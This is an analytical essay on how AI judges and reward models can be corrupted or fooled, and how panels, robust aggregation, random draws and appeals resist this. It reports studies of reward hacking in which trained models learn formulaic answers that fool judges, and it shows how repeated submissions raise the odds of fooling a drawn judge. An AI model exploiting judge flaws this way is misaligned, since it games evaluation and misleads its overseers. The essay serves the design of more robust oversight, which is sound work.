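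A laboratory will probably have to keep choosing its own reward models during training. It may need millions of verdicts and change the judge several times in a few weeks, which leaves no time for an outside body to appoint each one. The laboratory also has a strong interest in accuracy at this stage, because a bad reward model makes its own product worse. That interest weakens if customers cannot tell real quality from a high score. An outside body can therefore leave the reward model to the laboratory and appoint a held-out judge from an unrelated model family to grade the finished product.

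## Is a panel harder to corrupt than a single judge?

An outside body that appoints AI judges can seat several and let them vote. In the earlier bribery example, a panel of three doubles the price of a verdict, but only if its members err independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for deciding by majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose that several judges choose between two verdicts, that each is right more often than not, and that they err independently of one another. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and that its accuracy approaches certainty. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

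0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

and a majority of nine is right about 90% of the time.

How much a panel improves on a single judge depends on how independent its members' errors are. Suppose each judge errs on 30% of cases. A panel of three that decides by majority vote errs only when at least two members err on the same case, which happens 22% of the time if their errors are unrelated. If the three always err together, the panel also errs 30% of the time.

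### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how far AI judges fall short of this ideal. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 of the sentence pairs described earlier, and Kohli treated the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. Across all pairs of judges, the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both judges err on exactly the same items.

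A formula from survey statistics converts this average into effective votes. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times that of a single judge. For n independent judges, it would be 1/n times. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine judges therefore carried about as much information as two independent ones. Five judges already carried as much as 1.96 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation of 0.391 could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label.

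Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason in writing first lowered the figure to 1.94, because they then made even more of the same mistakes.

Choosing judges from different families, as a strict recusal rule would require, did not help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes. Recusal can remove a judge's preference for models from its own family, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that models from different developers share.

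On three sets of such language questions, groups of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. Careless, random mistakes also lower the correlation between judges, so a panel can have many effective votes and still be inaccurate. The higher number therefore doesn't mean that each person was a better judge.

A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes among 32 models on the same kinds of questions. The panel's split reproduced the split among 100 people about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people picked at random would.

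### Is a panel more accurate than its best member?

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the same judges, with the same individual error rates, had voted independently. The table includes a fourth task, RewardBench, in which the judges picked the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel correct | Best single judge correct | Independent panel would be correct |
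|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (comparing answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 percentage points below independent voting. The best single judge beat the panel on three tasks and nearly tied with it on MNLI. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, and the best stable way of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

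*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* seems to contradict *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the paper that made AI panels popular. In it, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues had three small models from different families vote on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. They measured agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one set of questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 0.627, although GPT-4 cost at least seven times as much.

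Most of that lead was over GPT-4, which did unusually badly on this task. Telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. Kohli describes this as a comparison between a panel and an average judge, but Verga and colleagues also reported each member's score. The panel beat its best member by 0.763 to 0.749 and by 0.906 to 0.902 on two sets of questions, but lost by 0.867 to 0.873 on another. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since a panel easily beats a poor judge but has little or no advantage over a good one.

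An operator also needs cases with known answers to tell which judge is the good one. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) chose judges using one set of labelled examples and tested them on another. The full panel of seven beat the best single judge on three of seven tasks. On LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions, the best single judge was right 68% of the time and the full panel 67%. A method that consulted three or four judges per case, chosen for what each added to the others, reached 73%.

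Similarly, Li and colleagues improved panels of the five or seven most accurate models by replacing one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25 to 56%. They chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so the gain in accuracy may partly be luck. Still, a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can improve a panel more than another strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes.

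### What a corrupted minority can do

A panel may be harder to corrupt than a single judge even if it is no more accurate on ordinary work than its best member, because a trick that works on one judge doesn't affect the others. In Verga and colleagues' tests, for example, individual judges tended to overrate their own model's answers, while the panel's scores deviated from human scores more evenly across models. The protection a panel gives depends on how its scores are combined.

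Suppose nine judges would each give a weak piece of work 4 out of 10, but its maker gets some of them to give it 10.

| Corrupted judges | Mean | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.33 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If two of nine judges are corrupted and give a 10 instead of the honest score of 4, the mean rises to (7 × 4 + 2 × 10) / 9 = 5.33, while the median, the middle score, stays at 4. But if five of the nine judges, a majority, share a flaw that the work exploits, the median jumps to 10, which is further from the honest score than the mean is.

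*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) extends this idea to judges that score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. This method can give less weight to a combination of scores that is far from the other judges' scores, even when each score looks plausible separately.

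The method comes with a mathematical bound. If a share a of the judges is corrupted, and all the others are within a distance r of the correct scores, the geometric median is no further from the correct scores than

r × (1 − a) / √(1 − 2a).

With two corrupted judges out of nine, the bound is 1.04r, so the corruption does almost no damage. With four, it is 1.67r. The bound grows without limit as a approaches one half, and it no longer applies with five corrupted judges. No other way of combining the scores could fix this without outside information, because five judges who share a flaw look exactly like five honest judges outvoting four mistaken ones.

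In practice, nobody knows how many judges will be corrupted on a given case, so Acharya and colleagues add an allowance β to the expected share of corrupted judges, a, and calculate how likely the actual share is to stay within a + β. When judges' failures are correlated, that probability is at least 1 − 1/(β²n), where n is the number of effective votes. Since a + β must stay below one half, β² is always less than 0.25, and this minimum is above zero only if n is greater than 4. Acharya and colleagues' panels of three had about 1.5 effective votes. With correlations as high as theirs, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.3, so the theorem gives no guarantee for panels like these.

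The experiments are more encouraging. Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three from 13 models and replaced up to half of the individual scores with corrupt ones. When they replaced 30% of the scores with a random mix of the highest and lowest marks, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. With no corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%.

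The geometric median had a much larger advantage over the mean in a test with wildly inflated scores, where its error was 9.2 and the mean's was 4,951, about 540 times as large. This is weak evidence about real panels, because both errors are larger than the entire scale, which runs from 0 to 4. A simple check that scores lie within the scale would have prevented most of the damage.

More importantly, the tests corrupted scores at random. If each of three judges is independently corrupted 30% of the time, two or more are corrupted in only about 22% of cases. Manipulation through the submitted work does not affect the judges independently, because they all read the same text.

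### Why agreement is weak evidence

It is tempting to treat disagreement among judges as a warning and agreement as reassurance. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showed mathematically why this can fail. They divide a judge's error into a part that the whole panel shares and a part that is the judge's own. Averaging the scores of J judges leaves an error with variance

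shared variance + (individual variance / J).

Adding judges reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge, which are also the only errors that make judges disagree. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were two points better. No analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so someone has to compare the scores with an outside reference.

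A shared error is especially harmful when the evaluated system can try many answers and submit the highest-scoring one. Afrin and Shihab prove that, with K attempts, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the panel's error. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the individual error has a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 attempts, the limit is 3.4 points for a single judge, 1.8 for a panel of nine, and 1.5 for an infinitely large panel. With 10,000 attempts, the limit for the infinite panel rises to 2.1 points. A panel therefore makes this kind of search less effective but doesn't stop it.

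### Panels in training

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for a panel, because the system being evaluated keeps adjusting to whatever the judges reward. In 2023, two groups studied panels, or "ensembles", of five reward models.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine a panel's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In tests that picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the last two prevented judge hacking, but the mean did not when a quarter of the labels used to train the reward models were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the last two also needed a small penalty that kept the evaluated system close to its original behaviour.

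These experiments used a larger AI model in place of human judgment, and the same model had labelled the data used to train the reward models. The experiments could therefore show where the five reward models differed from the larger model, but not where the larger model was wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in later training. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. But the members of every type of ensemble shared weaknesses. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused a formulaic style of answer.

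More recent work with language models as judges has found the same limit. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school arithmetic. Its reward depended on how confident four judges, including the model itself, were that the answer was correct. The scores were smoother than with one judge, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answer was wrong. Giving a single judge the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, which adding three judges had not done.

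Training on a panel's verdicts can also teach a model the judges' shared doubts. In Yue and Vance's experiments, strict judges from different laboratories often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former countries such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct factual answer, at least two of the other three did too in 76 to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals. The two models trained on these votes then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before. Nobody had tried to corrupt the panel, but anyone who knew of the shared doubt could have predicted its verdicts.

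### Buying a committee for almost nothing

Bribery is a separate problem that affects even panels whose members judge independently. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) showed that an outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for less than the price of bribing one member.

In his example, three neighbours own a green space, and a developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it. The sale needs two votes. It would cost each neighbour the equivalent of, say, $100, so all three oppose it. The developer offers each of them $1 for voting yes, plus $100 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A yes vote is decisive when exactly one of the other two also votes yes. Each neighbour then faces these results, in dollars:

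| How the other two vote | Voting no | Voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 100 + 1 = 1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 + 1 = −99 |

Voting yes is $1 better in every row, so all three vote yes. The sale passes three to none with no single vote decisive, so the developer never has to pay the $100. The neighbours lose $300 between them and receive $3. If one neighbour had decided alone, the developer would have had to pay more than $100.

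The neighbours can see what is happening and still be unable to prevent it. If they all promise to vote no, each can gain a dollar by breaking the promise, so they would need a binding contract. The scheme works for committees of any size unless the decision must be unanimous.

It also requires the outsider to make believable promises and to know how each member voted. A key condition in the version of Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* published in 2007 is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently. If the developer can pay only for individual votes, or only for the final result, the price goes back up to two full bribes, about $200.

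However, a buyer who cannot single out decisive votes may still get a discount. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider three members who would each lose a private amount if the buyer wins, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. To be certain of winning by bribing two members, the buyer must offer each of them 1, for a total of 2. If the buyer bribes all three, each member knows that the other two votes will probably be enough without theirs, so an offer just above 8/27 is enough for each, for a total of about 0.89.

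Penalties for individual judges make these schemes more expensive. The judges in the earlier example each had a minimum price of 25 because they risked punishment for a corrupt vote, whatever the panel decided. Suppose each would also lose 100 from a wrong decision. Bribing two of them in the ordinary way would cost 2 × (100 + 25) = 250. Dal Bó's scheme would cost only 3 × 25 = 75, because the buyer must compensate all three for the risk of punishment but none for the wrong decision. The judges' concern for a good decision therefore offers little protection when each expects to be outvoted.

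### Could the same thing happen to AI judges?

Most AI judges in current experiments gain nothing from their verdicts, so the scheme applies more easily to the companies that supply them. For example, three suppliers might each stand to lose reputation if their panel approved a bad product. A laboratory could promise each supplier a small contract for a favourable verdict, and full compensation for that loss if its verdict decided the result. Keeping the individual verdicts secret would make such a promise harder to carry out.

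A related problem could arise without any bribery if a developer trained judges by rewarding them for agreeing with the majority. Suppose three judges assess a flawed answer, and two of them each independently accept it with a probability of 0.6. If the third judge accepts, it will be in the majority unless both others reject, so its chance of the reward is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If it correctly rejects the answer, its chance is only 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Training would therefore push it towards accepting.

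This incentive favours acceptance only when the other judges are more likely than not to accept, whereas Dal Bó's makes a yes vote better whatever the others do. An interested party would have to find work that slightly more than half of the judges' verdicts already favour, and training would then make the judges more likely to accept it. Rewarding judges for matching known correct verdicts, instead of one another, avoids the problem.

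### Requiring every judge to agree

Dal Bó's scheme fails under a unanimity rule because when a proposal passes, every yes vote was needed, so the buyer has to pay everyone in full. Some AI panels already use this rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests committees of models that accept a piece of database code only if every judge approves it.

Requiring a unanimous vote makes a panel reject more good work. One of the judges in Wang's training experiments initially passed 80% of correct answers and 26.5% of wrong ones. If three such judges erred independently, a majority vote would pass 90% of the correct answers and 17% of the wrong ones. A unanimity rule would pass only 2% of the wrong answers, but it would also reject almost half of the correct ones. The rule would also make sabotage easier, since a competitor who wanted good work to fail would need to corrupt only one judge.

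Even this protection depends on the judges making their errors independently. If all three always accepted the same wrong answers, requiring a unanimous vote would still let through 26.5% of wrong answers, the same share as a single judge.

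## Does it help to draw judges at random?

With a fixed panel, a briber knows whom to bribe. If the court instead draws its judges by lot just before the hearing, the briber has to pay people who may never get the case.

### Choosing jurors on the morning of the trial

Ancient Athens relied on a random draw to assign jurors. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC account attributed to Aristotle, says that a general named Anytus was the first to bribe a jury, after a failed command at Pylos. At that time, jurors probably sat in the same court all year, so a litigant could find out who they were.

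By the time of the *Constitution*, the courts drew their jurors on the day of the trial. Officials put the jurors' name tickets into the rows of an allotment machine, and black and white dice decided which rows would serve. Each chosen juror then drew a letter that stood for a court and received a staff in that court's colour, which stopped him from slipping into another court. A large case might have 501 jurors from a pool of about 6,000, so bribing 1,200 people in the pool would have bought about 100 votes on average.

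Many US federal trial courts also assign new cases at random, but they announce the judge at the start of a case that may last for years, so the draw does little to prevent a later bribe. It does stop litigants from choosing their judge, as long as the draw includes more than one. In the early 2020s, a single judge heard nearly all new civil cases filed in Amarillo, Texas, so plaintiffs could choose him by filing there.

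Whoever controls which judges hear which cases can also corrupt the assignments. Richard LeFevour, who ran Chicago's traffic court in the 1970s, put judges who cooperated with bribery in the courtrooms that heard drunk-driving cases. A federal jury convicted him in 1985 after an undercover investigation called Operation Greylord.

### How often the draw picks a corrupt judge

Suppose 5 of a court's 21 judges are corrupt and would favour a certain party. If that party can choose its judge, it always wins. If the court draws one judge at random, the chance of a corrupt one is 5/21, or about 0.24.

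A panel of three has a corrupt majority if it contains two or three corrupt judges. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five corrupt judges and 16 ways to add an honest one. There are also 10 ways to choose three corrupt judges, and 1,330 possible panels in total. The probability is therefore

(10 × 16 + 10) / 1,330 = 0.13.

| Corrupt judges out of 21 | One drawn judge is corrupt | Corrupt majority on a panel of three | Corrupt majority on a panel of nine |
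|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Drawing a larger panel helps a lot when few judges are corrupt, but it makes things slightly worse once most of them are. With AI judges, the effect depends on how many share the flaw that a particular piece of work exploits. AI judges' errors are correlated, so a flaw found in one may well be present in most of the pool.

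### Hiding the price instead of the name

A briber may know who the judge is without knowing how large a bribe the judge would accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models an inspector who can destroy the evidence of an offence in return for a bribe. Suppose the offence is worth 40 to the offender, a report would cost the offender 100, and the authorities detect 20% of false reports. An inspector who is caught keeps the bribe but loses w, the amount by which the job pays more than other work. The inspector therefore accepts any bribe above 0.2w.

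If everyone knows the bonus, it must be 200 to deter the offence. The bribe then costs 40, which is all that the offender would gain.

The employer could instead pay a bonus of 200 to a random 40% of inspectors and nothing extra to the rest, without telling offenders who gets it. A bribe of 40 still uses up the offender's whole gain. The 60% of inspectors without a bonus accept a tiny bribe, but the other 40% report the offence, so the offender's expected gain is 40 − 0.4 × 100 = 0. The average bonus falls from 200 to 80. Using more bonus levels, set by Ortner and Chassang's formula, reduces the average to about 47.

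New York police once did something similar. Officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors could no longer assume that a modest bribe was safe.

Random bonuses fail if inspectors can prove to offenders what they earn. They can also backfire when inspectors differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, because offenders already face some uncertainty. Ortner and Chassang show that random bonuses deter more crime for the same money if weak scruples are more common than strong ones over the relevant range, and that equal bonuses work better if strong scruples are more common.

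The same calculations apply if the employer varies the chance of detection instead of the pay. An evaluation body could do this by privately telling each company that supplies AI judges how many of that company's verdicts it will recheck. However, the offender in the model gets only one chance to offer a bribe. An offender who could safely make repeated offers would soon learn how large a bribe was needed.

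### Drawing an AI judge for a finished product

One-off evaluation is the closest AI equivalent to the Athenian courts. The evaluator draws a judge only after developers have submitted their finished work. A developer may know which models are in the pool, but it cannot tune its work to the one that will be used.

Drawing judges at random helps if work that fools one judge does not fool the others, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training and gave them to a Llama judge. The results were measured on a scale called h, where 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored between −0.18 and 0.05, so they gained little or nothing with the Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, so part of the deception carried over, although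 a few of these answers were actually correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found that such errors transfer between model families.

The evaluator must also limit the number of attempts. If a trick works on one of five judges, it has a 20% chance of success in a single draw. With ten submissions and a new draw each time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Keeping the same judge for every attempt would prevent repeated draws, but the developer would then learn which judge to target. Counting only the first result, or publishing all of them, is safer.

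### Why a random judge in training acts like an average

Reinforcement learning amounts to a very large number of attempts. Suppose that there are K judges, that judge j gives answer y the score Sⱼ(y), and that the developer draws a judge afresh for every answer. If each judge is equally likely, the expected reward r for the answer is

E[r | y] = (S₁(y) + S₂(y) + … + S_K(y)) / K = S̄(y),

which is the judges' average score. In its simplest form, the training procedure multiplies the reward by g(y), the change in the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely. This change does not depend on which judge comes up, so the expected update is

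E[r × g(y)] = E[S̄(y) × g(y)].

On average, the model therefore gets the same training as if all K judges scored every answer and the developer took the mean of their scores.

For example, suppose that three out of four judges give a certain kind of wrong answer 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1, while all four give correct answers 0.6. If one judge is drawn at random for each answer, the wrong answers average 0.7, so training favours them even if the model has no information about which judge scored each answer. A single score is a noisy signal, because scores for the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 0.35. But over 100 such answers, the uncertainty in their average falls to about 0.035, which is small compared with the difference of 0.1 between wrong and correct answers.

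If only one of the four judges had the flaw, the wrong answers would average 0.3 and training would discourage them. A random draw can therefore protect against a weakness peculiar to one judge. So can averaging the judges' scores, which Coste and colleagues found almost always worked better than using a single reward model. A developer who runs all four judges can also use the lowest score, which would be 0.1 for the wrong answers in either case, but a developer who draws one judge at a time cannot.

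The equivalence is not exact when the procedure divides scores by their standard deviation within each group of answers, as Wang's does. Suppose one judge gives two answers 0.90 and 0.10, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.52. The average clearly favours the first answer. But if each judge scores the pair alone, normalisation turns both judges' scores into +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other, so they cancel out. The difference is usually small when the judges' scores are similarly spread out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, mentions a version of the procedure that avoids this problem by leaving out the division.

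The added noise may be tolerable, but how often the developer draws a judge probably matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups of answers lowered performance by at most 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 4.7. If a random judge behaves like this kind of noise, drawing one judge for each group is better than drawing one for each answer. It also avoids comparing an answer graded by a strict judge with one graded by a lenient judge.

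### What happens when developers rotate judges?

There is little direct evidence. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with four reward models, using several ways to choose between or combine them. The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of questions about common sense, mathematics and general knowledge.

| Source of the training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
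| Average score of all four reward models | 73.7% |
| One reward model drawn at random for each batch | 74.7% |
| The reward model with the best benchmark score | 74.9% |
| Pairs of answers on which the four agreed most | 75.4% |
| A reward model chosen by a method that learns which one helps most | 76.3% |

The random draw did about as well as the best-rated reward model and one point better than the average, too small a difference to support a firm conclusion. Training used the scores only to decide which of two answers was better. A random draw therefore follows the share of judges that prefer an answer rather than their average score, so the equivalence above is only approximate. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure judge hacking. The clearer advantage of a draw is that it takes less computation, because the developer runs one reward model at a time instead of all four.

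Some developers rotate the judge's instructions instead of the judge. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents software that draws a prompt at random for each call, so that the model being trained cannot adapt to a single prompt. The paper reports no test of whether this works. By the argument above, a model trained this way would adapt to the average of the prompts. Kohli's experiments give another reason for doubt, because rewording the prompt barely changed how often judges made the same mistakes.

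Some experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) imitate a pool in which only some judges have a flaw, although they did not rotate AI judges. The researchers trained models on arithmetic, checking the answers with an accurate program to which they had added deliberate errors. When the program randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, a small Qwen model still solved 82% of new problems, compared with 86% when the program made no errors. When it accepted every answer that contained a certain word, the model learnt a useless method associated with that word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

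The researchers then made this second flaw unreliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learnt almost normally. If judges were drawn at random from a pool in which half shared a flaw, that flaw would also work half the time, so random draws could prevent this kind of collapse.

The models could learn to solve around 90% of these problems honestly, which may explain why they eventually stopped pursuing an 80% chance of an undeserved reward. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds only 30% of the time, exploiting a flaw in half the judges might still be the best way to earn a reward. Averaging the judges' scores would leave the same incentive to exploit the flaw.

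In another test, Egashira and colleagues used the correct program in some steps and the flawed one in the rest. Using the correct program in one step out of ten restored most of the progress when the flaw had only stopped the models from improving further. When the flaw had caused collapse, the same proportion only delayed the collapse, but using the correct program in every second step prevented it.

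Even then, the models mostly kept the habit that fooled the flawed program and combined it with correct working. The flawed program accepted nearly every answer, so the models had no score differences to learn from, and the useful training came from the steps with the correct program. Rotation among AI judges can work this way only if some of them lack the flaw and the draw picks them often enough.

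## What can an appeal correct?

Unlike recusal, panels and random draws, an appeal takes effect after the verdict, when the losing side asks a second judge to reconsider the case. In the earlier bribery example, a 50% chance of reversal cut the value of a corrupt verdict from 40 to 20. But somebody has to bring the appeal, and when an AI judge is too generous, the party best placed to complain has often gained from the verdict and so has little reason to appeal.

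### Why courts wait for a complaint

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explained why a state that wants fewer wrong verdicts may do better to spend money on a second court than to spend more on every trial. Litigants have information about mistakes in their own cases, and those who were wrongly judged gain the most from an appeal. The second court therefore hears only some of the cases, and errors are more common in these than in the rest.

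This sorting depends on what an appeal costs. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gives the condition under which only wronged litigants appeal:

Rc > c + f > Rn,

where Rc is the expected return from appealing a wrong verdict, Rn is the return from appealing a correct one, c is the litigant's own cost and f is a fee. Suppose that a favourable verdict is worth 100, and that an appeal succeeds 90% of the time against a wrong verdict and 20% of the time against a correct one. Rc is then 90 and Rn is 20. If an appeal costs 10 to prepare, every loser will bring one. A fee of 50 raises the cost to 60, and only the wronged litigants still gain.

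Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that this arrangement undermines itself. If only wronged litigants appeal, the second judge can infer from the appeal alone that the first verdict was wrong, and can reverse it without studying the case. Litigants who deserved to lose would then appeal too. Shavell answered that court rules should forbid this inference, but Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would obey. With AI judges the rule is easy to enforce, because the operator can send the case to a second model without mentioning the first verdict.

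Appeals can also deter bad verdicts. In the basic model of *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the judge foresees which decisions the parties will challenge. If the correct award is 100 and an appeal costs either side 10, neither side gains by appealing an award between 90 and 110. A bribed judge who would like to award 150 therefore stops at 110, since anything higher would provoke an appeal and end in an award of 100. The threat of an appeal reduces the distortion from 50 to 10, even though no appeal takes place.

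An AI judge with fixed parameters can't anticipate an appeal unless its prompt mentions one, and even then the prospect of reversal may not affect its verdict. So for most AI judges, an appeal can correct a bad verdict but probably can't deter one. The company that supplies the judge might still care about a public record of reversals.

### Appeals against machine-marked essays

School exams already have appeals against automated markers. In Massachusetts, a computer trained on essays scored by people marks essays in the state tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an article on Boston.com, reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed in July 2025 that some scores did not fit the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who reread it gave it a 6. The testing contractor then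 found a technical fault and rescored about 1,400 of the state's 750,000 essays.

People also mark 10% of the essays to check the computer's scores. If the state chose these essays at random, the sample should have included about 140 of the faulty scores, but the investigation began only after the district complained. A teacher who knows the pupil can see at once that a zero is implausible, and this knowledge is the kind of private information Shavell had in mind. However, a teacher has less reason to report a 6 that should have been a 0.

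Texas has a much larger system of appeals. School districts can ask for a person to rescore an essay, and the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* sets a charge of $50 if the score does not improve. This fee discourages weak appeals more selectively than Shavell's, because those with a valid complaint pay nothing. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025 and 35% came back with higher scores. At $50 for each of the others, the district would owe about $176,000, or $93 for every score that rose. A high school principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the $50 themselves. A fee can therefore deter poor people even when their complaints are valid.

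*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores went up. The success rate fell from nearly 30% to 21%, as one would expect if districts had begun with their strongest cases. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored essays when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level, which may have also lowered the success rate by removing some strong cases from the requests.

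Texas does not allow a rescore to lower a mark, so all these corrections went in the pupils' favour. If the markers are sometimes too generous, appeals leave those errors in place. The Texas software is simpler than a language model, but language models may make more errors of this kind. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which language models marked more generously than humans. Few students appeal against a mark that is too high.

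### A hundred errors that nobody reports

Suppose an AI judge assesses 500 good submissions and 500 weak ones. It rejects 10% of the good ones and accepts 20% of the weak ones. Developers have a reason to appeal the 50 wrong rejections, but no one has a reason to appeal the 100 wrong acceptances, because those errors benefit the evaluated system.

Corruption on behalf of the evaluated system always falls into the second group. Shavell's 2006 model includes a version in which only one party can appeal, as when someone applies for a state benefit or a promotion. Appeals then have no effect on decisions that are too favourable to that party. In the earlier example, the bribed judge could award the full 150 if only the person receiving the money could appeal.

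An appeal open to every rejected submission can increase the number of errors. The table assumes that the second judge has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently and makes the final decision.

| Who gets a second hearing | Good work rejected | Weak work accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Only good work that the first judge rejected | 5 | 100 | 105 |
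| All rejected work | 5 | 180 | 185 |
| All accepted work | 95 | 20 | 115 |

In the third row, developers appeal 400 weak submissions that the first judge correctly rejected, and 20% of these appeals succeed. A fee could deter such appeals, but only if developers know which of their submissions are weak. Without a fee, appealing to an AI judge takes so little effort that a developer might as well appeal every rejection.

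Reviewing every acceptance removes 80 of the 100 false acceptances. It also rejects another 45 good submissions, but ordinary appeals can correct those rejections because the developers have a reason to complain. Both kinds of review need a second judge with different weaknesses. If the second judge repeats all the first judge's mistakes, the total stays at 150 in every row.

An appeal should also concern exactly the same work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which one model proposes changes to an agent's instructions and another model grades them. After a rejection, the first model can revise its proposal up to three times, with access to the grader's objections. A proposal that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may just be better suited to that grader.

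### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, every wrong verdict gives the losing developer a reason to appeal and to look for whatever misled the judge. This resembles Shavell's basic model, in which two parties want opposite results and appeals restrain errors in both directions. The argument comes from theory, not from experiments on AI judges.

Whether appeals reduce errors depends partly on who appeals. Suppose the judge gets 150 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, and a second judge is equally accurate but errs independently. If every loser appeals, the second judge decides all 1,000 cases and also gets 150 wrong. If 80% of the wronged losers appeal but only 10% of the other losers do, the number of errors falls to about 61. For appeals to be this selective, losers must be able to see the winner's answer, which the winner may want to keep confidential, and recognise when their own was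 better.

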